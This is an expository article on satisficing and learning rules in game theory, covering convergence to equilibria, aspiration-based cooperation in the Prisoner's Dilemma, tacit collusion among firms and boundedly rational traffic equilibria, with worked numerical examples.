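The only equilibrium is (B, L, X), where each player gets 9. At twelve other profiles, exactly two players are satisfied and get 1 each, while the third gets 0. If play starts at one of these, (M, C, X), only player 3 can move. Switching to Z leaves player 3 dissatisfied. Switching to Y satisfies player 3 but makes player 2 dissatisfied. If player 2 then moves to R, player 1 becomes dissatisfied instead. Every permitted move from the twelve profiles leads to another of the twelve, so players who start at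 one of them never reach the equilibrium.

At the remaining 14 profiles nobody is satisfied, so all three players redraw. If they choose all actions with equal probability, they are twelve times as likely to land on one of the twelve profiles as on the equilibrium. Players who start at random therefore reach the equilibrium only one time in 13.

This game meets all three of the proof's conditions, so the result is false as stated. It fails even if players don't know their best responses. If each player instead requires a payoff of at least 1, the same players are satisfied at each profile as before.

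### When random redrawing works

Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that, with uniform draws and best response as the test, players reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability one from every starting point if and only if every profile can lead to an equilibrium through a sequence of moves in which only dissatisfied players change their actions. If such a sequence always exists, there is a number of rounds τ and a positive probability ρ such that players starting from any profile reach an equilibrium within τ rounds with probability at least ρ. The chance that they have not reached one after mτ rounds is then at most (1 − ρ)ᵐ, which shrinks towards zero as m grows. The argument does not depend on the test being best response, so it also repairs the result for thresholds.

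Two players who change course only when dissatisfied can always reach an equilibrium if the game has a pure equilibrium in which at least one of them would lose by switching to any other action. This is easiest to see when both would lose. Suppose one player is dissatisfied and moves to their equilibrium action. The other player's only best response is their own equilibrium action, so if they are not already playing it, they are now dissatisfied and can switch to it.

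Random draws also succeed in some games where sensible improvements fail. In another example from the same paper, two players get 9 each at one profile, but in one corner of the payoff table they cycle as in the coin-matching game, with payoffs of 1 and 2. Players who accept only improvements never leave that corner, because the first step out lowers the payoff of the player who takes it. A player who draws at random sometimes takes that step, which leaves both players dissatisfied, and they can then find the better profile.

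### Testing for regret

These rules search for pure equilibria, which many games lack. In 2006, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed a rule called regret testing, which also finds mixed equilibria. Players choose a probability for each action and keep these probabilities for a long period, during which they occasionally try an action at random. At the end, they compare each action's average payoff in these trials with their average payoff the rest of the time. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, they pick new probabilities at random. Otherwise they keep the old ones for another period. They don't need to know anything about the other player, even that there is one.

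Foster and Young proved that in any finite two-player game, players who follow this rule will, with high probability, be close to a Nash equilibrium at any late enough date. The tolerance must be small, trials must be rare and periods must be long. As Yongacoglu and colleagues note, the proof relies on a property of two-player games: moves by dissatisfied players alone can always lead to a Nash equilibrium. Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi later extended the result to most games with more players. In their version, a satisfied player also redraws occasionally, which helps players escape traps like the one in the three-player game.

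Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem doesn't apply to players who test for regret, because they jump to new strategies at random, but most of these jumps don't bring them close to equilibrium. In the coin-matching game with payoffs of 0 and 1, when both players draw new strategies, only about one pair in a hundred leaves each player within 0.05 of the best payoff available against the other's strategy, and testing each pair takes a whole period of play.

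### Content, hopeful, watchful, discontent

To test for a best response, players must estimate how well their other actions would have done. In Young's trial-and-error learning (2009), players remember only an action and the payoff it used to bring, which serves as a benchmark. Each player is also in one of four moods. A content player repeats the remembered action but occasionally tries another, and adopts it only if its payoff is higher than the benchmark.

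The other moods are responses to changes caused by other players. If a content player's payoff falls when they have not experimented, they become watchful and repeat the same action. If the payoff recovers, they become content again, since another player's experiment probably lowered it briefly. If it stays low, they become discontent. A player whose payoff rises becomes hopeful, and raises the benchmark if the improvement lasts. Discontent players choose an action at random every round and settle on it with a probability that increases with its payoff.

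This hesitation before settling can free the players in the three-player game. At (M, C, Y), player 2 gets nothing and might draw R, which pays 1. Under the one-bit rule, player 2 stops there, and only player 1 is then free to move. With hesitation, player 2 may stay discontent and so be able to draw again. If player 2 plays R for two rounds without settling, player 1 becomes discontent as well. Both then act at random and can make player 3 discontent too, after which all three may find the profile that pays 9.

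Young proved that in most games with at least one pure Nash equilibrium, players who follow this rule spend nearly all their time at such an equilibrium if they experiment rarely enough. The exceptions are games with tied payoffs or with groups of players who cannot affect the rest. The players never settle permanently, because even content players keep experimenting.

Pradelski and Young (2012) changed how likely players are to accept a new action, so that high payoffs make them much more likely to settle. Players then spend most of their time at the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In games without a pure equilibrium, they favour profiles where the total payoff is high and no player could gain much by deviating.

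In 2014 Jason Marden, Young and Lucy Pao proposed a rule with only two moods, content and discontent. It favours the profile with the highest total payoff, even if that is not an equilibrium. In the two-road example, it selects 45 drivers on road A and 55 on road B, which makes the average trip seven and a half seconds shorter than the even split selected by Pradelski and Young's criterion. Drivers on B could each save about two minutes by switching, but a content driver hardly ever tries the other road and seldom settles on it after trying. This makes the rule better suited to programming the turbines of a wind farm, one of the uses Marden, Young and Pao had in mind, than to predicting what commuters will do. Their proof also requires experiments to become exponentially rarer as the number of players grows.

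### A satisficing path from every starting point

A satisficing path is a sequence of profiles in which a player who is already best responding does not change strategy. Dissatisfied players may switch to any strategy, even one that makes them worse off. If players must choose single actions, the three-player game has profiles from which no satisficing path leads to its pure equilibrium. But in *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that if players may randomise, every finite game has a satisficing path from each mixed profile to a Nash equilibrium.

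The main idea of the proof is to make more players dissatisfied before trying to satisfy them. Take (M, C, X) again, where only player 3 can move. Player 3's best response is Y. Suppose player 3 instead plays Y with probability 3/4 and X with probability 1/4. This is still not a best response, so player 3 remains free to move. Player 2 now gets 1/4 on average from C and would get 3/4 from R, so player 2 is dissatisfied too. Player 2 moves to L and player 3 returns to X. At (M, L, X) all three players get nothing and are dissatisfied. Player 1 then moves to B, and each player gets nine.

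In general, the construction keeps making more players dissatisfied for as long as it can. If it reaches a profile where nobody is satisfied, everyone may move, so they can all go directly to any Nash equilibrium. But some players may stay satisfied whatever the dissatisfied players do, as long as those players remain dissatisfied. One example is a player whose current action is best whatever the others do.

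In that case, the proof holds the satisfied players' strategies fixed. The dissatisfied players then play a smaller game among themselves, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that these players can get as close as they like to this equilibrium while all remaining dissatisfied. The other players stay satisfied at each of these nearby profiles, because otherwise the construction could have made one more player dissatisfied. Payoffs change continuously with the probabilities in the players' strategies, so the other players are also satisfied at the equilibrium itself. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, and the dissatisfied players can move straight to it. With n players, the whole path takes at most n moves.

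Yongacoglu and colleagues state explicitly that this is not an algorithm. An outside analyst who knows the whole game picks each step. The last step may require all the players to jump to a Nash equilibrium at once, and finding one is the hard problem they started with. Random search alone does not solve this, because players who draw their probabilities at random will almost never hit an exact mixed equilibrium.

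The natural remedy is to let players stop when they are within ε of their best payoff. This creates more outcomes at which everyone can stop, but it also means that more players keep their strategies fixed before play reaches one. It is an open question whether paths to these outcomes exist in every game with three or more players. The existing proof does not apply here because it relies on players being exactly indifferent at certain points.

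### From paths to learning rules

Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) answered the question with a tolerance for symmetric games in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*. They studied games in which the players' actions also affect the conditions they face next, as when traffic today wears down the road drivers will use tomorrow. Such a game is symmetric if all players have the same actions available, and swapping two players' actions swaps their payoffs and changes nothing else.

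Their proof gathers players into a growing group that all use the same strategy. By symmetry, either everybody in the group is within ε of their best payoff or nobody is. If they all are, a dissatisfied outsider copies the group. If none are, the whole group copies an outsider. Either way the group grows, until the players reach an ε-equilibrium or are all dissatisfied with the same strategy. If all 100 drivers end up on road A, for example, everybody would rather be on road B, so all of them are free to move to the even split.

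Apart from the final jump, players on this path only copy strategies that somebody is already using. The path therefore also exists if all players must choose from the same finite grid of strategies, provided the grid is fine enough to contain an ε-equilibrium. On such a grid, players who redraw at random when dissatisfied reach an ε-equilibrium with probability one. Yongacoglu and colleagues also proved that paths with a tolerance exist in all two-player games, but that proof does not work on a grid.

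To use this result, players must find out whether they are within ε of their best payoff. During each long phase of the learning algorithm, they keep their strategies fixed. Each player sees the current conditions and their own costs, but not the others' actions, and estimates the long-run cost of each available action. At the end of the phase, players whose strategy looks good enough keep it, and the others choose a new one, sometimes at random. If the phases are long enough, the players reach an ε-equilibrium with high probability.

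A recent revision of the paper with the three-player game contains a similar algorithm that does not need symmetry. Each player's strategy is one fixed action for each condition. Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that the algorithm leads to equilibrium in any game where every profile has a way out, as long as the phases are long enough and the players can get from any condition to any other. They tested it on a game with two players, two conditions and three actions. Each player had nine strategies, and only one of the 81 combinations was an equilibrium. The share of runs at the equilibrium rose over 300 phases of 30,000 rounds each, or nine million rounds. Players spent most of those rounds measuring how good their strategies were, because they could change strategy only once per phase.

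### Responding with one of the best few actions

A game has many more resting points when players settle for any of their top k actions. In Pradelski and Tarbush's top-k response dynamic, each player becomes active at random times. If something has changed since they were last active, they pick one of their top k responses to the current profile, each with positive probability. Otherwise, they keep their action. Unlike under the one-bit rule, a player whose action is already among the top k may still switch after another player has moved.

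The definition needs a small correction because it has players look for changes only from the round in which they last acted. If they all act in the same round, they respond to the old profile and together create a new one. No one sees a change after that, so they all stay put, even if the new profile is not an equilibrium. If they instead look for changes from one round earlier, starting with the profile they were responding to, play can settle only at a k-satisficing equilibrium.

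Pradelski and Tarbush prove that, for any k of at least 2 and a bounded number of actions, the share of random games in which this process can fail to reach an equilibrium falls exponentially with the number of players. No comparable result is possible for k = 1, because many of these games have no pure Nash equilibrium.

The theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and in a random game it can take extremely long. Suppose every player has three actions and k = 2. When one player moves, each of the others usually faces a new combination of actions. Each player's current action is among their two best responses to that combination with probability 2/3, whatever happened earlier. With n players, the new profile is therefore an equilibrium with probability (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹. For ten players this is one in 38, so they may reach an equilibrium within a few dozen moves. For 100 players it is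 about one in 3 × 10¹⁷. The feature of random games that makes k-satisficing equilibrium so precise when there are many players also makes an equilibrium hard to find.

### How long must any rule take?

Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour showed in 2010 that there is a limit to how much faster a cleverer rule could find equilibria. If players initially know only their own payoffs, any procedure that finds a pure Nash equilibrium whenever one exists must, in some games, take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players. They proved the same for exact mixed equilibria, and Babichenko and Rubinstein later extended that result to approximate ones. For correlated equilibria, the number of bits that players must exchange grows only polynomially.

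The bound for pure equilibria comes from a problem in which two people each have a list of N yes-or-no entries and want to know whether any entry is "yes" on both lists. In the worst case, they can do little better than have one of them read out the whole list.

A simple game with n players, each with two actions, can encode this problem. Each combination of actions by players 5 to n stands for one entry, so each list has 2ⁿ⁻⁴ entries. These players get a constant payoff, whatever anyone does. Players 1 and 2 know the first list. If the current entry on it is "no", they play the coin-matching game against each other, and one of them always wants to switch. If it is "yes", they are indifferent. Players 3 and 4 do the same with the second list. The game has a pure equilibrium exactly when some entry is "yes" on both lists.

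Only the first four players have anything to reveal, and each reveals at most one bit per round. A procedure without randomness therefore needs more than 260,000 rounds in the worst case with 24 players, and about 275 billion with 44. Randomising reduces these numbers by at most a constant factor.

The time needed to reach an equilibrium still grows exponentially with the number of players when they have lower standards. Suppose that players 1 to 4 only want to win when they are matching coins and are otherwise satisfied with anything, while the rest are always satisfied. A satisfaction equilibrium then exists exactly when the lists share a "yes", so finding one takes just as many rounds. The same argument works for players who only want to avoid their worst action if we replace each pair matching coins with three players in the remainder game, where somebody is always playing their worst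 response.

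## What happens when the standard of satisfaction follows experience?

Simon's aspiration level rises and falls with a player's experience. Economists usually model this as a weighted average,

new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × latest payoff,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a driver has a limit of 27 minutes and today's trip takes 31. With λ = 0.9, tomorrow's limit is 27.4 minutes, and with λ = 0.99 it is 27.04. The closer λ is to 1, the more slowly aspirations follow experience. A satisfied player repeats their action, as with a fixed threshold, and a dissatisfied player changes it, either always or with some probability.

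Much of the interest in this rule comes from games where optimising players do badly. Players whose aspirations adjust with experience can end up cooperating in such games, even though they know nothing about each other and do not intend to cooperate.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma by hand

The best-known game of this kind is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners do best as a pair if both keep silent, but each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. In general terms, each player can cooperate or defect, with payoffs such as these (the row player's comes first):

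| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always pays one more than cooperating, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Suppose two players have defected for so long that both aspire to exactly 1. They are satisfied and would keep defecting forever, but then something outside the game raises player 1's aspiration to 1.2. If λ = 0.9 and dissatisfied players always switch, play continues as follows.

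| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Aspirations before the round | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects | defects | 1, 1 | 1.20, 1.00 | player 1 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0, 3 | 1.18, 1.00 | player 1 |
| 3 | defects | defects | 1, 1 | 1.06, 1.20 | both |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.06, 1.18 | nobody |
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.15, 1.26 | nobody |

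In round 2, player 1 cooperates and earns nothing, but this gives player 2 a payoff of 3, which raises player 2's aspiration above 1. When both defect again in round 3, the old payoff disappoints them both, so they switch at the same time and reach an outcome that satisfies them both. From then on their aspirations rise towards 2, and mutual defection becomes less and less acceptable.

If aspirations move quickly, this fails. With λ = 0.5, player 1's aspiration drops to 0.55 after the payoff of 0 in round 2. Player 1 is therefore content with mutual defection in round 3, and only player 2 switches. In round 4, player 2 gets 0 and player 1 gets 3, the reverse of round 2. The players keep taking turns exploiting each other, with a round of mutual defection in between, and average 1.25 each instead of 2.

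Slow updating also protects cooperation once the players have found it. Suppose both aspire to 2 and player 1 defects once by accident. Player 1 gets 3 and keeps defecting, while player 2 gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, which is less than they aspire to, so both return to cooperation. This works for any λ above one half. At one half or below, the payoff of 0 lowers player 2's aspiration to 1 or less, so player 2 is satisfied with the payoff of 1 from mutual defection.

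Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, gave the same account of players who adjust the probability of each action instead of switching outright. They compared the result to a trigger strategy, in which a player deliberately punishes a defection by defecting, though satisficers do this without planning it. A player who defects gains only briefly, because the other player becomes dissatisfied and changes action. A best response takes the other player's action as fixed and so leaves out this reaction, which is why play can settle at an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium.

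### What the theorems assume

The example relies on convenient numbers and on both players switching with certainty. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) made the probability of switching depend on how far the payoff falls short of the aspiration. Players update their aspirations as above, but occasionally an aspiration also "trembles", or moves at random. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if updating is slow enough and trembles are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time. The result also covers some two-player, two-action games of coordination and common interest.

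Without trembles, two players who both defect and aspire to 1 would never stop defecting. But frequent trembles would keep interrupting cooperation. In the example above, raising one cooperator's aspiration from 2 to 2.2 starts a disturbance that lasts 18 rounds. Cooperation can also take a long time to emerge, because players stuck in mutual defection must wait for a rare tremble, and slow updating delays every later adjustment.

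In *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games*, Pazgal (1997) studied satisficing without trembles in games where one profile is best for both players. When each player has two actions, satisficers select that profile with probability close to one. This case is easier because nobody gains by leaving the best profile.

It also matters whether aspirations change during play or only afterwards. In *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998), each player keeps one aspiration for the whole game, and it must equal the player's long-run average payoff. One can think of each generation of players basing its aspiration on the previous generation's experience. An outcome is stable if play returns to it after a small, one-off disturbance to one player's choice probabilities.

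Under this definition, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both players aspire to 1 and defect, and one of them tries cooperating. That player gets 0 and is likely to go back to defecting. The other gets 3, which would raise that player's aspiration if aspirations could move, but here it stays at 1 and defection remains satisfactory. Bendor and colleagues show that a stable outcome in which each player settles on one action is broadly one of two kinds. Either it is efficient, so that no other outcome is better for both players, or, like mutual defection, it is a strict Nash equilibrium in which one player's deviation cannot hurt the other.

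In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (2001), the same three economists let aspirations change between rounds, each of which consists of many plays of the game. After a round, players adjust their aspirations according to the gap between those aspirations and their average payoff. Aspirations stay fixed within a round, so a single lucky payoff cannot make a player dissatisfied with defection the way it did in the table.

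### Starting too low or too high

If two players start with aspirations of 0.5 and defect, they get 1 and are satisfied. Their aspirations rise towards 1 but never pass it, so they keep defecting. Two players who start with aspirations of 1.5 and defect are dissatisfied, and if both switch, they cooperate from the second round. In a model without trembles, the starting aspiration can therefore decide the outcome, and players with little experience may have no good way to choose it.

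Aspirations that are too high cause a different problem. Suppose players aspire to the best payoff they have ever had, and each has received 3 before. No outcome gives 3 to both, so at least one of them is always dissatisfied. If dissatisfied players toss a coin to choose between the two actions, both will cooperate in an eighth of the rounds, both will defect in three eighths, and they will choose different actions in the remaining half. Their average payoff is 1.375, well below the 2 they would get by settling for mutual cooperation.

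A weighted average avoids this trap because it falls when payoffs fall short of it. But *Naive Reinforcement Learning With Endogenous Aspiration* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) shows that when payoffs are random, it can keep a person choosing alone from settling on an action. If the best action sometimes pays 1 and sometimes 0, the person's aspiration ends up somewhere in between, so every 0 is a disappointment that pushes them away from that action.

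Small changes to the rule can also change the prediction. In Yi's model (*Essays in Economic Theory*, 2014), players keep a running valuation of their current action as well as a satisficing level. They leave the action and revise the level only when both the latest payoff and the valuation fall below that level, so one bad payoff need not make them move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these players end up either always cooperating or always defecting, depending on how they have played before. Karandikar and colleagues use similar-sounding assumptions but predict cooperation most of the time from any start.

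### Firms that aspire to the average profit

So far players have judged their payoffs by their own past. Firms may have to judge theirs by what other firms earn, since shareholders can replace managers whose profits stay below average. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, modelled an economy of very many markets, each with two competing firms. A firm keeps its strategy if its profit is at least the economy-wide average, and otherwise tries a new one.

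Suppose the firms in every market play the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where cooperating means keeping prices high. Dissatisfied firms toss a coin between cooperating and defecting. If 10 per cent of markets start with two cooperating firms and 60 per cent with two defecting firms, the economy develops like this:

| Period | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
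| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 37.5% | 30% | 1.51 |
| 3 | 40% | 34% | 26% | 1.57 |
| 19 | 91% | 5% | 4% | 1.93 |

Two firms that both defect earn 1 each, which is below average, so they both toss coins, and a quarter of such markets become cooperative each period. In a market with one cooperator, the cooperator earns nothing and tosses a coin, while its rival earns 3 and keeps defecting. Both firms are satisfied only when both cooperate. The share of markets where this happens can only grow, which raises the average that all other firms must match.

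Dixon proved that the share of collusive markets tends to 100 per cent in a broad class of games, as long as some markets are collusive at some point. Both firms must be able to earn equal profits while reaching the highest joint profit. In the long run, aspirations must be no lower than the average profit and no higher than the collusive profit. Dissatisfied firms must have at least some minimum chance of trying each strategy. Otherwise, they may imitate, experiment or choose best responses, and they need not know that they have a competitor.

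The result fails in instructive ways when these conditions do not hold. If dissatisfied firms always choose a best response, they always defect, so no new market ever becomes collusive. Even a tiny chance of choosing something else restores the theorem. If a lone defector earns 6 instead of 3, a market with one defector has an average profit of 3, which is more than two cooperating firms earn. The economy-wide average can then exceed 2, and even cooperating firms become dissatisfied. Strategies keep changing, with both firms cooperating in an eighth of markets, one of them in half and neither in three eighths. (Dixon's text swaps the last two shares, but the average profit it reports, 2.125, fits only this order.)

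Unequal costs are a more practical difficulty. If one firm in each market has higher costs, it earns less than average even when every market is collusive, so it keeps experimenting and collusion breaks down. In an example, Dixon restores collusion by giving inefficient firms somewhat lower aspirations. But with those lower aspirations, two defecting firms can also be satisfied if the average falls low enough, and the economy may stay partly competitive.

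Convergence can also be slow when firms have many strategies. Dixon simulated markets in which each firm chose one of 21 output levels and dissatisfied firms drew a new level at random. When both firms in a market redraw, their chance of picking the collusive pair is one in 441. At first more markets settled at the Nash equilibrium than at collusion, because the equilibrium profit was still above average. Once the average rose above the equilibrium profit, the firms in those markets all became dissatisfied together and moved to various other output levels, which lowered the average for a while. Profits eventually reached the collusive level, but with sharp falls along the way.

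In 2002 Jörg Oechssler also used the population's average payoff as the aspiration, and found cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in oligopoly. Dixon contrasts his result with one by Fernando Vega-Redondo, who studied a single market where firms imitate whichever competitor earns most. As long as the price covers its costs, the firm that produces most earns most, so the others copy it until the market is perfectly competitive and nobody makes a profit. The results differ because Vega-Redondo's firms look only at their direct rivals and learn to undercut them, whereas firms that look at the whole economy learn that their own market could be more profitable.

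### Who pays for the cooperation?

What economists call cooperation in these models is good for the players, but it may also affect other people. The two prisoners in the story cooperate by keeping silent, which is bad for anybody who wants the crime solved.

In Dixon's simulated markets, collusion harms customers more than it benefits the two firms. Production is free, and the price is 1 minus the firms' total output. At the Nash equilibrium each firm produces 1/3, so the price is 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9. If they collude, each produces 1/4, the price rises to 1/2 and each earns 1/8. Together the firms gain about 0.028. Their customers lose about 0.097, three and a half times as much, through the higher price and the purchases they no longer make.

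Bendor and colleagues likewise found that for two competing firms without capacity limits, the only stable outcomes in which each firm settles on one action are those with maximal collusion. The firms don't have to communicate or even think about each other's reactions. Dixon's policy conclusion is that markets tend to become collusive by themselves, under pressure from investors who expect normal profits. This conclusion is weaker for real markets, because his model assumes identical markets with exactly two firms and no new entrants. If high profits attract a third firm, the old division of the market may no longer satisfy any of them.

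Whether cooperation between satisficers is good therefore depends on how it affects people outside the game. Outsiders lose nothing if two neighbours stop dumping rubbish on each other's land, but if two sellers stop competing, their customers lose more than the sellers gain.

### Changing partners

Dixon's firms always face the same competitor. In a large population, people may meet somebody new each time, so a defector may never face the victim again. Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999) studied this case in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*. In their model, players meet a new partner every period and share one aspiration, which follows a population statistic such as the average payoff. Dixon reports that they found conditions under which some cooperation always survives.

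A simplified version shows why cooperation is only partial. If a share x of the population cooperates, the average payoff in the game above is 1 + x. Suppose everybody aspires to this average and all dissatisfied players are equally likely to switch. Cooperators are dissatisfied when they meet a defector, and defectors when they meet another defector. The number who stop cooperating is therefore proportional to x(1 − x), and the number who start is proportional to (1 − x)². These are equal when x is one half. If more than half cooperate, defectors meet each other too rarely to replace the cooperators who switch, so cooperation falls back.

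Fixed neighbours again help cooperation. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2012), players interact with their neighbours, and a dissatisfied player tries to adopt a neighbour's strategy. With a fixed, moderate aspiration, almost everybody can end up cooperating, even when defection is quite tempting. With a very high aspiration, nobody is ever satisfied, so everybody keeps imitating and the benefit disappears. In *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2021), Shi, Wei and colleagues let aspirations follow payoffs, but different initial aspirations still led to different outcomes.

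### Many players in one dilemma

In all these models each interaction involves only a few people. Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*, extended the Prisoner's Dilemma to N players who each divide M units of a resource between a common project and themselves. If player i gives uᵢ units and the average gift is ū, player i receives

(ū − k·uᵢ) / (M(1 − k)),

where k is between 1/N and 1. A unit given to the project raises ū by only 1/N but costs the giver k, so everybody is best off giving nothing. Yet all players receive 1 if they all give everything, and 0 if nobody gives.

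The players start with high aspirations, update them by the weighted average and choose at random when dissatisfied. At first no outcome satisfies them. As their aspirations fall, full cooperation is typically the first outcome that satisfies everybody, and if they happen to reach it in time, they stay there. In simulations with two players, the average payoff was close to 1 and fell only slowly as M rose to 20.

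With more players it fell much faster. At ten players and moderate M it approached one half, which is what players get by always choosing at random. This happens because all the players must hit on cooperation at the same time. For example, if ten players can each give one unit or nothing, and k = 0.5, full cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies everybody until aspirations fall below 0.8. With λ = 0.99 and payoffs averaging one half, aspirations take about 50 rounds to fall from 1 to 0.8. Even if all ten players redraw in every one of those rounds, the chance that they all give is 1 in 1,024 per round, or about 5 per cent over the 50 rounds. Raising that to 90 per cent would take some 2,400 rounds, and λ would have to be about 0.9998. Each additional player doubles the time required.

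Stimpson and Goodrich also checked whether selfish players can exploit a satisficer. If all others give nothing, the satisficer's best reply is to give nothing too. As its aspiration falls, this is the only satisfactory action for a period, which is longer when the aspiration updates more slowly. When the satisficer can give up to five units and λ = 0.99, the period lasts at least 21 rounds, enough to find the action with a probability of over 97 per cent. With λ = 0.9, the guaranteed probability is below 20 per cent, and the satisficer may get used to being exploited.

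This protection does not extend to every game. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, showed that the same rule cannot guarantee players their maximin payoff, the most they could secure if everybody else tried to harm them. They fixed this by adding trembles that move aspirations towards levels that have produced high payoffs. The revised rule guarantees the maximin payoff in all games with finitely many players and actions. In most of these games, players who all use the rule can also reach a nearly efficient outcome. The revised rule is more complicated than the original, under which a player only compares a payoff with an average.

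### Noisy payoffs and two speeds

All these rules have trouble when players cannot measure their payoffs exactly. If a good outcome has an average payoff of 2 but the measurements vary evenly around 2, a player who aspires to 2 is disappointed about half the time and keeps abandoning it.

Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, addresses this by making both actions and aspirations respond gradually. Each player has a probability for every action and, after each round, raises the probability p of the action just taken to

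p + ε(1 − p)φ,

where ε is a small step size. If the measured payoff is at least the player's aspiration, φ equals the payoff. If it falls short, φ is smaller, though still above zero. With ε = 0.01, a satisfactory payoff of 2 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 51. If the same payoff is disappointing, φ might be only 0.5, and the probability rises to 50.25 per cent. No single measurement changes much, so errors largely cancel out. The players also tremble, choosing an action at random with a small probability.

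Aspirations follow payoffs even more slowly, for instance with a step size of ε², or 0.0001. A player's aspiration therefore stays almost constant while their choices change, and serves as a steady standard of comparison.

The convergence result covers weakly acyclic games, in which players improving their payoffs one at a time can reach a pure Nash equilibrium from any profile. Every potential game is weakly acyclic, including the two-road game. Payoffs must be positive and measurement errors small. Chasparis proves that as trembles become rarer, the players spend nearly all their time close to states in which each repeats a single action. If the steps are also small enough, these states are pure Nash equilibria. The result holds for any number of players and, unlike in some earlier methods for noisy payoffs, they don't have to coordinate their experiments.

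Chasparis underestimates how often a better action takes over after a tremble, because the estimate used is the chance that the player then picks that action every time. The action can also take over if the player sometimes returns to the old one along the way. With ε = 0.01, a first payoff of 2 gives the new action a probability of 2 per cent. If it pays more than the old action, its probability rises on average from there, so it must take over in at least 2 per cent of cases, whereas the estimate is far below one in a billion. Improvements are therefore much easier than Chasparis supposes. This helps play to reach an equilibrium, but it casts doubt on the paper's method for predicting which equilibrium the players favour, since that method compares these estimates.

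In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 1 added to every payoff to make them all positive, Chasparis's rule leads to mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium. Under Karandikar and colleagues' rule, a victim of defection soon switches, which takes away the defector's gain. Under Chasparis's rule, the victim is just as dissatisfied but hardly changes its behaviour, because even a disappointing payoff slightly strengthens the habit that produced it. This gives the defector time to get used to defecting. When the victim eventually defects by accident, it gets a higher payoff than it did by cooperating, so it gets into the habit of defecting too.

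## How are very large populations modelled without optimal play?

Road planners have to forecast the choices of hundreds of thousands of drivers, and most of their forecasts assume that every driver takes the fastest route. The British engineer John Wardrop stated the resulting condition in 1952: all routes in use between two places take equally long, and no unused route would be quicker. Planners call this condition user equilibrium, and it is the traffic version of a Nash equilibrium.

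In 1987 Hani Mahmassani and Gang-Len Chang relaxed the condition in a study of when commuters set off along a single congested road. *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational* (2023) describes their travellers as satisfied if their cost is within an "indifference band" of the lowest possible cost, with the width of the band reflecting their aspiration level. The result is a boundedly rational user equilibrium. For route choice, *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) defines this as an assignment of drivers to routes in which no used route takes more than ε longer than the fastest one. Drivers switch only if they would save more than ε, so this is an ε-equilibrium for traffic.

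Suppose each of the 100 drivers on the two roads stays put unless the other road is more than five minutes faster. Every split from 40 to 60 drivers on road A is then stable. With 40 drivers on A, trips take 22 minutes on A and 27 on B, and with 60 they take 28 and 23. Across the stable splits, the average trip takes between 24.9 minutes, with 45 drivers on A, and 26.0 minutes, with 60, compared with 25.0 at the Nash split. Some researchers set the tolerance as a percentage instead. If no used road may take more than 10 per cent longer than the other, the stable splits have 46 to 54 drivers on A.

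The tolerance only adds outcomes to the Nash split, so the planner loses the single forecast that user equilibrium provides for these roads.

With more routes, the possible outcomes also become harder to describe. Suppose road C always takes 29 minutes. If drivers tolerate less than four extra minutes, nobody will use it, because the faster of the other two roads never takes more than 25. If they tolerate five, some drivers may use it. *Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium* (Di, 2014) gives a method for finding the critical tolerances at which new routes come into use.

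In this example, splits of 60, 40 and 0 drivers and of 48, 46 and 6 drivers on roads A, B and C are both stable. Halfway between them, at 54, 43 and 3, the drivers on road C lose 5.4 minutes and want to switch. A planner therefore can't assume that the average of two stable forecasts is stable. Di notes that the set of equilibria usually has gaps of this kind, which is one reason few researchers have developed methods for calculating it. According to *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, there is still no efficient method for large networks.

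### When a closed road reopens

Which stable split occurs depends on what happened before. Suppose the drivers start at the even split, and roadworks then add ten minutes to the trip on road A, so that it takes 35 minutes, against 25 on road B. Drivers leave road A until 40 remain, when the trips take 32 and 27 minutes and the difference is back within their tolerance. When the works end, the trip on road A falls to 22 minutes, but the 60 drivers on road B tolerate the five-minute difference and stay there, so road A permanently loses a fifth of its traffic. Optimising drivers would have left only 30 on road A during the works, but would have returned to the even split afterwards.

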